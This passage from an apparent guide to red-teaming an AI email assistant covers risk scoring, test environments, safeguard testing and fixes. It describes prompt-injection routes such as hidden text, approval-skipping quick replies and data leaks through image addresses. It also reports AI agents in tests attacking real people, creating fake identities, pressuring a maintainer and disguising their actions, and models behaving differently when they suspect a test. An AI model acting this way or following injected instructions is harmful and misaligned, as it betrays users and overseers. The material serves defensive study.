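| Average | | 2.5 (very likely) | 1.17 (unlikely) |

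A matrix then combined impact and likelihood into a rating. Four threats were rated critical: opening the windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, and a worm that spreads from one user's contacts to the next. Two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. The paper reports that 73 per cent were rated high or above, but its own list shows 10 out of 14, or 71 per cent.

Thirteen of the 14 threats had the same likelihood rating, so the ranking depended almost entirely on impact. The exception was phishing, which needs the victim to hand over details. The result was close to Microsoft's rule, although the method's matrix rates a critical but very unlikely threat as low, which Microsoft warns against.

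"Very likely" here also means only that the attack is easy. The six factors cover what an attack requires of the attacker, but not what the attacker would gain or whether anyone has tried it. Even if a burglar could open a window through a calendar invitation, forcing it with a crowbar may be simpler.

Nassi and colleagues then estimated the risk that would remain if Google added five defences, such as asking the user to confirm certain actions and keeping agents' data separate. All the threats fell to medium or lower. However, the new average likelihood score of 1.17 is just below the "moderately likely" threshold of 1.2. If an attacker could prepare in under a month instead of taking up to a year, the average would be 1.33 and the theft of emails would be rated high again. The researchers based these scores on reasoning about what an attacker would need, so a team should attack the defended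 product before relying on them.

The example assistant's makers could reuse the six factors, but they would need a different money scale. Nassi and colleagues were assessing risks to private individuals, so they rated any loss above $10,000 as critical. On that scale, the stolen bid and the theft of every customer's mail would get the same financial rating.

### OWASP's severity score

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts that score for agents. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* dates version 0.8, a draft for community review, to March 2026. The calculation has two steps:

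- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten properties of the agent, including its autonomy, tools and memory. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no defences to 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

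In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in a database that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks company data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 (medium), and the agent's factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, which brings the final score to 8.9, at the top of the high band. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by giving it fewer tools, because a patch alone would leave most of the risk in place.

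The score is less useful for ranking scenarios. OWASP's first six worked examples all score between 8.9 and 10, and five of them are rated critical. OWASP tells teams to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so a team with those five flaws would need another way to rank them.

Many of the ten factors will also be the same for every flaw in one product. If all ten and the two multipliers match, the formula ranks the flaws in the same order as CVSS. AIVSS should therefore be more useful to a company comparing flaws across several agents than to the makers of the example assistant. AIVSS leaves out the size of the customer's loss, so a stolen bid worth $1 million could score the same as one worth $1,000. OWASP is working on a companion method that uses decision trees to turn scores into decisions for a particular organisation.

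## Testing the scenarios against the whole product

The example assistant's makers decide to stage the bid scenario in full. They first need permission, because the red team will send malicious emails and try to steal a document, as a criminal would.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written agreement on what a red team may test, which methods and limits apply, and how the team reports. Sinha and colleagues list the obligations that the red team and the organisation whose product it is testing have to each other.

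| Subject | Host's duties | Red team's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Define the scope, the attackers to imitate, the priorities and the output it wants, such as a report or a demonstration | Advise from experience, then put the host's goals first and keep to the agreed threat models |
| Legal protection | Give testers reasonable protection if they act in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
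| Disclosure | Set a policy for reporting flaws, and allow publication after a grace period | Report flaws according to the policy |
| Other affected companies | Decide who will tell them, and keep the red team informed | Tell them if that is its job, and otherwise ask about progress |

The last row matters when several companies share a flaw. Sinha and colleagues mention researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

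The usage policies of leading providers often don't legally protect good-faith security research, which is a particular problem for a company that rents its model. If the example assistant's makers send hundreds of injected instructions, the provider might suspend their account halfway through the test. The makers therefore need written permission from the provider as well as from their own management.

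Their rules for the bid scenario fit on a page:

- The red team may attack a test copy of the assistant, including its mailbox connection, document search, memory and quick replies. It may not touch the live service or any customer's data.
- It may write only to the employees of an invented construction company.
- It has the same limits on time, money and emails as the broker in the scenario, and it practises on a separate copy.
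- Everyone stops if any message leaves the test network. A named engineer can shut the test down at any hour.
- If the red team finds a flaw that also affects the live product, it reports it the same day.

Testers who spend days playing distressed users may read a lot of upsetting material, so Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting their exposure and offering them support afterwards.

### A realistic but contained environment

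Wang and colleagues want testers to work in conditions as close as possible to a real user's. For a product built into an office workspace, some testers should behave like ordinary staff and others like an intruder who has logged in. Testing agents this way is expensive because somebody has to build the websites, computers and network traffic they interact with.

The makers of the example assistant invent a construction company with 40 employees, three months of email and 2,000 shared files. A dozen of those files mention the bid, and some are old drafts with different totals. If the current bid were the only document on the drive, the assistant would find it every time and the test would exaggerate the danger.

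The environment also has to be isolated from outside systems. Its makers set up a mail server that accepts messages to any address but delivers none beyond the test network. A second server stands in for the rest of the web and records every request for an image. The passwords work only in the test company and expire each evening. The firewall allows connections to only one outside address, the provider's, because the model runs on the provider's computers.

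The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends much the same for tests of AI systems' hacking abilities. It advises organisations to rehearse the emergency shutdown and to build a threat model of the test itself, covering how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain an agent.

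### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached people who had nothing to do with it. AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran the test 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

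In 10 of the runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, about one in five.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

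AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught it, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

The agents used a connection that AISI had opened on purpose, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope, but other agents misbehaved despite having all the instructions they needed.

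AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes, which AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes:

- Tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test.
- Monitoring that watches a test live and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- A review of how it designs tests and their environments, with extra checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

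It resumed most testing around the start of October. In a later account of the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

A team can also open a connection without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

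The example assistant's makers therefore test the network itself instead of relying on its description. Before each session, a script inside the test company tries to open a public website and to email an outside account that the makers own. If either attempt works, the session doesn't start. They also ask their model provider what it requires of testers, because CyberScoop reports that OpenAI is reviewing its conditions for stopping a test and how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access.

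### Checking whether the attack reached its goal

The bid scenario defines what counts as success, but the makers still have to detect it. Reading the assistant's replies is a poor way to do this, because the assistant might claim to have sent an email it never sent, or leak the price through an image address without mentioning it.

The makers instead put a different total in the bid for each attempt, such as $4,186,250, and search everything that leaves the invented company for that figure, including versions written in words or in common encodings. If the assistant sends the total from an old draft, the broker has failed, but the makers still want to know that a confidential document got out.

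Wang and colleagues expect that a breach will usually be a matter of degree, so the makers record how far each attempt got:

1. The filter blocks the email.
2. The assistant reads the email but ignores the instructions.
3. The assistant searches for the bid.
4. The price appears in a draft or an image address.
5. The price reaches the broker.

A product is better defended if all 300 attempts end at stage 2 than if 40 of them reach stage 4 and only the approval screen stops them, even though the attack success rate is zero in both cases.

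### Testing safeguards alone and together

Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards in a realistic setting and also one at a time, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. Two safeguards that miss the same attacks may be no better than one.

Suppose the makers send the same 200 attack emails to four versions of the assistant, with colleagues playing busy estimators. The figures are invented.

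| Safeguards switched on | Attacks that succeed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60% |
| Injection filter | 24 | 12% |
| Approval screen for every message | 30 | 15% |
| Both | 20 | 10% |

The filter alone lets through a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise work, and the approval screen alone lets through a quarter. If they failed independently, a twentieth of the attacks, or six, would get past both. In fact 20 do, because the emails that get past the filter look like ordinary business letters, and the estimators approve the replies to those too. The makers would gain more from a safeguard that works differently, such as a rule that the assistant can't open bid documents while it is answering an outsider.

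Monitoring is also a safeguard, so Wang and colleagues want red teams to try to finish an attack without triggering an alert. The makers connect the test company to the same alerts as the live product and don't tell the staff on duty when the broker will start. If the broker's third email triggers an alert, the company could block the sender before the other 17 arrive.

### Human testers and automated tools

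A person playing the broker may notice that quick replies skip the approval screen and redesign the attack to use them. But people are slow and dislike repetitive work, such as writing the same email 300 times. Three tools that can help are free to download, and each does a different job.

garak, from NVIDIA, resembles the scanners that security teams run on ordinary software. It sends a model a large collection of known attacks and uses detectors to look for signs of failure in the replies. PyRIT, which Microsoft's AI red team developed, is closer to a box of parts. Testers can use it to rewrite a prompt in many forms, have one model hold a long conversation with another and score the results. Promptfoo takes a description of an application, generates attacks to suit it and can repeat them whenever the developers change something. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company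 behind Promptfoo.

| Tester | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| People | Unexpected routes through the product, and deceptions that would fool a colleague | Failures that happen once in thousands of attempts |
| garak | Known weaknesses in a model, for example before switching to a new one | Harm that depends on the product's data and tools |
| PyRIT | Attacks that need several turns or many variations | Results that its scorer doesn't recognise |
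| Promptfoo | Attacks suited to a particular application, repeated for each release | Features that nobody put in the description |

Sinha and colleagues complained in 2025 that most open-source tools for AI red teaming were research code that few people maintained, and that they focused on the model and ignored the software around it. The first complaint is less fair to these three tools, which companies support. The second still matters to the example assistant's makers because, although a tool can generate the broker's emails, they have to write the code that delivers the emails to the mailbox, asks the estimator's question and checks the mail server for the price.

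Sinha and colleagues advise using tools to fix the easy problems first, since attackers also start with those. The makers run a scan overnight, fix what they can and save the ten days of human work for the remaining attack routes. They record each tool's version with its results, because an update can add new attacks and make an unchanged product look worse.

### How many attempts to make

If an attack has the same chance p of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2 per cent chance per try, an attacker has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

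| Chance per attempt | Over 20 attempts | Over 50 attempts | Over 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 95% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 99.8% |

The same formula can be used to estimate an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. Suppose the makers try 300 times and the broker never gets the price. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, so they can put the 95 per cent upper bound near 1 per cent. The rule of three gives the same answer by dividing three by the number of attempts, which is roughly equal to the bound.

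Even at 1 per cent per email, a broker who sends 20 emails has an 18 per cent chance of stealing the price. To bring the bound on the whole campaign down to about 2 per cent, the makers would need to see around 3,000 failed attacks in a row, and they would need a tool to run that many.

The bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the makers tried. If all 300 emails hide their instructions in white text, the result doesn't apply to an email that attaches a fake invoice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about tests of AI capabilities. A success proves that the system can do at least that much, but statistical predictions hold only for tasks drawn from the same set as those tested.

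Attempts are often less independent than they look. If one of 50 wordings of the broker's email always works and the others never do, the average success rate is still 2 per cent. But a broker who picks one wording at random and sends it 50 times has only a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, while one who tries all 50 is certain to succeed. The makers therefore spread their attempts over many wordings and report the results for each.

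One run can also affect the next. In the AISI incident, an agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The example assistant could do the same through its memory, so the makers restore the test company to its original state after every attempt, unless they are testing whether a malicious note survives.

As Wang and colleagues warned, the same flaw can score 100 per cent or 1 per cent, depending on how many failed attacks the team adds. So alongside the percentage, the makers report whether the broker reached the goal within the budget, how many emails it took and which attacks failed.

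The makers don't need to run the same number of attempts for every scenario. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps a test running while the results are uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough. If 30 of the first 40 emails succeed, another 260 will add very little, and the makers can move on to the next scenario.

### What published tests have found

*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, describes tests of a Claude agent that could operate a user's web browser. The tests included 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 per cent of the time with them. In one case an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation.

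Anthropic also tried a smaller set of four attack types that only work in browsers, such as form fields that a person can't see. The safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7 per cent to zero. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 per cent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with newer safeguards, against an attacker that adapted its methods. The attacks had also changed, so the fall from 11.2 to 1 per cent does not measure progress exactly.

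The US government's AI standards centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, showed in January 2025 that testing with only existing attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks, such as office work and banking, in which an agent reads text planted by an attacker. The best existing attack hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11 per cent of attempts. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them worked 81 per cent of the time.

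The centre also repeated its attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had an independent 57 per cent chance on each try, 25 tries would have raised it to almost 100 per cent. Success rates must therefore have varied widely between the attacker's goals, with some achieved almost at once and others hardly ever. An average hides this variation, which is a good reason to report each scenario separately.

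*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, describes a public competition in 2025 that tested far more attacks than any company's staff could write. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents based on 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by trying to make them leak data or carry out forbidden transactions. Raconteur, which attributes the same totals to AISI, reports more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4 per cent of attempts.

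The percentage is hard to interpret because it includes beginners' failures and many repeats of attacks that worked. Zou and colleagues also found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. This result is more useful to the example assistant's makers because the broker's 20 emails are within that range.

Companies have since replaced the models in all three tests, so these rates are not a reliable guide to how a current product will perform. The effect of stronger attackers and repeated attempts is more likely to still apply.

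### Recording the gap between test and reality

The makers' invented company will differ from a real one, however carefully they build it. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report such differences, and to assume a larger gap when they replace a dangerous task with a harmless one. The makers write down each difference they know of and which way it probably affects the result.

| Difference | In the test | In use | Probable effect on the result |
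|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Salaried testers with other work to do | A broker who gets paid only for the price | Makes the product look safer |
| Knowledge | Testers have seen the map of the product | The broker has to work it out | Makes the product look less safe |
| Approval | Colleagues know that a test is under way | An estimator is trying to get home | Makes the product look safer |
| Company data | Three months of invented email | Years of real email | Unclear |
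| Model's behaviour | The model may treat the company as fictional | The company is real | Unclear |

The last row has become harder to judge. Wang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model might recognise an experiment and "play along", especially if researchers threatened it or behaved theatrically. A model could also behave better because it suspects a test. The makers can remove obvious clues, such as employees called Test User 1, but they can't be sure which other clues remain.

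*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by rebuilding the July test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

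Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The example assistant's makers therefore count an attempt as a success for the broker if the assistant emails the broker the price, even after noting that the construction company looks invented.

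## Fixing what was found and revising the threat model

Suppose the broker gets the price in several of the makers' tests, each time through a quick reply that skips the approval screen, and the red team reports it. Before changing the product, the makers have to confirm the finding, decide what kind of problem it is and work out which change would do most to prevent it.

### Checking a report

A developer's own red team can supply logs and the exact steps that exposed a flaw, but outsiders often can't, and the forms they fill in may not help. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms cover only the model's name or leave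 the other details to a free-text box.

AI has also made it easy to write reports that look convincing. In July, the CVE Program (2026), which runs the main public register of software flaws, held a forum on flaws that AI tools find. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings, and speakers asked for short reports with evidence that the attack works.

Triage, the sorting of reports by type and urgency, starts with repeating the attack. One attempt isn't enough. If an attack works one time in ten, a team that tries it 20 times still has about a 12 per cent chance of never seeing it work.

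### Security flaws and content problems

Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, and its rules sort reports mainly by what the attacker achieves. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval or steal a model's parameters. The highest base reward, $20,000, is for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Multipliers can raise this to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

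Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to use the feedback feature inside each product to complain about what a model says. The feature records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

Longpre and colleagues report that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them and sends only content violations to other channels. A researcher would earn nothing for getting Gemini to write an offensive poem but might earn the top reward for showing that a malicious email can make it delete another person's files. Both news reports oversimplify these rules when they say that prompt injection is out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment problems. An outsider who wants to leak a victim's data through an AI product would often use prompt injection.

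In August 2023, Microsoft announced its own severity classification for AI flaws (Microsoft, 2023). The November 2024 version gives the same technique different ratings depending on the result.

| What prompt injection lets the attacker do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or act with their privileges, with no action by the user | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to do something, such as click | Important |
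| Influence the output only | Content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

If a stranger slipped an advert into one of the example assistant's summaries, that would be a content-related issue. The stolen bid is a security flaw, but its rating depends on whether the estimator's question to the assistant counts as a user action. The makers decide that it doesn't, consistent with EchoLeak's "zero-click" label, and rate the flaw critical.

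*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among the policies that took a position, ten accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them, while three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent entirely.

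Some reports fit neither group. A customer might use the example assistant to send thousands of polite scam emails, with every part of the product working as intended. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied to AI products before the new programme, define this kind of problem as an abuse risk. A company should fix a security loophole, but when someone can abuse a useful feature, it should usually keep the feature and make large-scale abuse harder, for instance by limiting how many strangers an account can email in a day.

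A content problem can also be more serious than a security flaw. If the assistant gives the wrong notice period for a contract, the mistake could cost the customer a year's fees, though no bounty programme would pay for a report of it. The makers use the distinction between content problems and security flaws to decide who should investigate, and rank each problem by its likely cost.

### Whether a model can have a numbered flaw

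Once a company confirms a security flaw, it may register it with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives each flaw a number so that users of the affected software can check whether they have fixed it. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) worked through what might happen if machine learning flaws received these numbers too. People in the industry still disagree about whether they should.

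NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most proposals to assign a CVE number to a model's flaw actually describe bugs in the software that loads or serves the model, tampering with the model's files or training data, or general properties of machine learning, such as a tendency to memorise training data. Companies can track tampering with supply-chain checks. If a general property were given a CVE number, users would learn only that their model shares a weakness with every other model, and they would have no fix to install.

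NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection. When an attacker extracts data through a badly written web form, the database is working as designed, so the flaw is in the application that exposed it. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. Such a model is a file that users can identify and delete.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that the register should cover more. It points out that the CVE Program has always recorded flaws but not malicious components, so defenders may find no entry for a backdoored model or a poisoned dataset. It would rather expand a system that security teams already use than build a new one. The two companies largely agree about backdoored models and differ mostly on how much else the register should include.

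Practice so far supports NVIDIA's position. The CVE Board's AI working group reported in October 2025 that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). In November 2026 Amazon registered a CVE entry for a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted development tool, that could let an outsider run commands in a customer's workspace. The entry is for Kiro Web, and Amazon fixed the service without customers having to do anything. But the flaw could be exploited only when the agent ran on particular models, and the entry names five of them as examples. Anyone checking whether a similar product is at risk would need to know which model it uses, so an entry for an application should also record the model.

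### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Programmers can often fix an ordinary security bug with a small code change, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Researchers have made little progress on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model misreads them, despite more than a decade of work.

Ordinary computing has a few problems like this. Spectre is a family of design flaws in modern processors, and the system that routes traffic between internet networks is insecure by design but too widespread to replace. The industry blocks the attacks it knows about, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds layers of defence.

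Sinha and colleagues advise cyber red teams to recommend the same layered defences for AI, and to record a class of weakness separately from each instance of it. Security catalogues already do this: the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, while the CVE register lists particular flaws in particular products. The CWE entry for prompt injection is *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, and 32 flaws in the CVE register referred to it by early December 2026. That count is rough, because one of the 32 is a flaw in an IBM operating system that appears to have nothing to do with language models.

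If the example assistant's makers file the broker's attack as "prompt injection", they can never close the ticket. They therefore open a permanent record for the class, "the assistant may follow instructions in outside text", and a separate ticket for the instance, "quick replies skip the approval screen", which an engineer can fix in a week.

The permanent record describes the risk that remains after fixes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection leaves such a risk. Security engineers have long known about the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw, but David C considers language models inherently confusable because they have no built-in way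 to tell instructions from data. Developers can make attacks less likely and less harmful, but if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

He also warns that companies could repeat the history of SQL injection as they add language models to most kinds of software. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and it took a decade of data leaks for safer defaults to spread.

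### Design changes that limit the damage

If nobody can stop a model from following malicious instructions, it makes sense to limit the consequences when it does. David C recommends relying mainly on safeguards in ordinary code, which apply the same rules whatever the model has read.

The principle of **least privilege** is that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. David C passes on a simple version for AI from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing text from someone drops to that person's privileges. If this rule were applied strictly, the example assistant couldn't open any company document while reading a supplier's email, because the supplier couldn't either. That would make it useless for answering suppliers' questions, so its makers compromise by letting it search most shared files but not bids, contracts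 or salaries.

The prompt builder can separate trusted from untrusted content by putting clear markers around outside text and telling the model to treat it as data. David C says this makes injection harder, but warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. For memory, Microsoft suggests requiring outside validation before an agent saves anything, and controlling the format of what it saves. The example assistant could store a preference such as "short replies" from a fixed list, but not a free-text note that a supplier should receive updated prices.

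**Limits on outgoing data.** The makers close both of the broker's routes. They require quick replies to outside addresses to go through the approval screen, and they stop the chat window from loading images from other companies' servers.

David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's tool use and everything it reads and writes. The example assistant's logs contain private emails, so its makers restrict access to the logs and delete them after 90 days.

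### Choosing a fix for the example assistant

The makers can't finish all of these changes before the next release. To choose among them, they divide the broker's attack into three stages and estimate from their test logs how often each stage succeeds. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The malicious email reaches the model: 0.6.
2. If it does, the model follows the instructions and finds the price: 0.2.
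3. If the model finds the price, the price gets out: 0.5.

Each figure is conditional on the stage before it, so the makers can multiply them. The chance that one email succeeds is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

Their model provider offers a newer model that follows hidden instructions half as often. Switching to it would reduce the second figure to 0.1 and the total to 0.03. They could instead make the changes to quick replies and images, which they expect to reduce the third figure to 0.05 and the total to 0.006. Some risk would remain at that stage because a busy estimator may approve a message without reading it.

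| Change | Calculation | Chance per email | Chance over 20 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 6% | 71% |
| Newer model | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 3% | 46% |
| Limits on outgoing data | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.6% | 11% |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.3% | 6% |

The last column assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently, which is only roughly true.

The limits on outgoing data reduce the risk more than the newer model does, because they cut the likelihood of their stage to a tenth while the newer model only halves the likelihood of its own. A tenfold cut at any other stage would help as much, but the makers know how to achieve one with ordinary code at the point where data leaves, and nobody can promise them a model that is ten times harder to fool. The limits also help against other scenarios, such as a contractor who hides instructions in a shared file, and they might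 even stop the salary figures from reaching the wrong Sam.

The makers should measure every stage again after changing one, because the change can affect the other stages and make the old estimates misleading. Suppose the newer model ignores crude attacks but still falls for emails that read like ordinary business letters. The resulting replies also look ordinary, so they get out more often, perhaps 70 per cent of the time instead of 50. The total is then 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.042, so the newer model has removed less than a third of the risk instead of half.

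### Regression tests

A regression test recreates the conditions of an old failure after each change to a product, to check that the failure hasn't come back. The makers can test part of their fix without using the model. A script tries to send a message to an outside address through the send-mail tool without approval, and the test passes if the tool blocks the message. The tool is ordinary code, so one run per release is enough.

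They also need to replay the broker's attack against the whole product, but at a success rate of 0.6 per cent, 300 emails would produce about two successes, too few to show whether a new release is better or worse than the last. Testing the exit separately is more efficient. If the testers start with 300 drafts that already contain the price, a rate of 5 per cent should produce about 15 successes, and a large change would be easier to see.

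The tests should include attack emails with wordings the developers haven't seen. Otherwise the developers may adjust the filter until it blocks the old emails without learning whether it would block a new one. The tests should also include normal work, because customers will ask the makers to switch the safeguard off if it stops an estimator from sending a price to a genuine client.

The makers run the full set whenever their provider changes the model, even if they haven't touched their own code. The Kiro Web flaw depended on which model the agent used, so changing the model could plausibly bring back a problem the makers thought they had fixed.

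### Turning scenarios into detection rules

Attacks will sometimes succeed despite the fixes, so the makers also need to detect them. The bid scenario describes what the broker does at each step, so the makers can work out what each step would leave in the logs.

| Step | What the logs might show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | A new account sends its own assistant many versions of the same hidden instruction | Review the account |
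| Poison | An email contains text that a person couldn't see | Remove the text and keep a copy for investigators |
| Hijack | The assistant reads an outsider's email, then tries to open a bid the employee didn't mention | Refuse and record the attempt |
| Persist | The assistant tries to save a note based on an outsider's email | Refuse unless the employee confirms it |
| Impact | An outgoing message or image address contains a figure from a confidential file | Hold the message and alert someone on call |

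The early steps of an attack are the most useful to detect. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed. The broker practises on a rented copy of the assistant, where the makers can see the attempts but the construction company can't.

Some attacks are visible only in a record of the full prompt. Microsoft describes a finance analyst who clicks a link to a news article and asks an AI tool for a summary. The link ends with a "#" followed by an instruction to make the summary highly negative. Browsers don't send that part of a link to the website, so the site's logs don't contain the instruction. The tool copies the whole link into its prompt, and the analyst gets a biased summary. A team that logs prompts can find the instruction and fix the tool so that it removes everything after the "#" before adding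 a link to its prompt.

Detection rules also produce false alarms. The example assistant writes five million summaries a day, so a rule that wrongly flags one in 100,000 would raise 50 false alarms a day. The makers let software handle the common signals and call a person only when several of them occur in the same session or when confidential data is about to leave.

They close the ticket for quick replies once the fix is live, the regression tests pass and a staged attack triggers the right alerts. They keep the record for the wider class open, with their latest estimate of the residual risk and a date for the next review.

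### When to revise the threat model

A fix changes the product, so the team should at least update the map. Some events should prompt it to go through the whole threat model again:

- The product gains a tool, a data source or a permission.
- The makers switch to a different model.
- A new type of customer brings new assets, as a hospital would with patients' records.
- A test or a real attack succeeds by a route that no scenario described.
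- Someone publishes an attack on a similar product.

A scheduled review of the threat model, perhaps once a year, is also useful because small updates that nobody thought worth a review can add up to a large change in the product.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

Microsoft has publicly revised a threat model. In April 2025, its AI red team published a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail. The team began with failures from its own tests, had other groups at Microsoft check the list and then interviewed outside practitioners. The taxonomy separated failures that only agents can have, such as those in messages between agents, from older problems that agents make worse, such as bias. Much of this first version was a forecast, because few companies had agents in wide use.

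Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* presents the taxonomy's second version, from June 2026, and gives four reasons for the update. Open-source agents had spread quickly, and an audit of one of them, OpenClaw, found 512 flaws soon after its launch. The Model Context Protocol had become the standard way to connect models to tools, and 99 flaws in related software were registered in 2025. Agents that operate a computer screen had moved from research into products. Finally, the red team had a year of results from testing real agents, which confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others.

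The new version adds seven categories. For each one, Microsoft advises teams to ask whether it can happen in their product, under what conditions, and what would prevent or detect it.

| New category | What happens | Does it apply to the example assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside plug-in, prompt template or tool description contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Yes, if the makers take any of these from outside |
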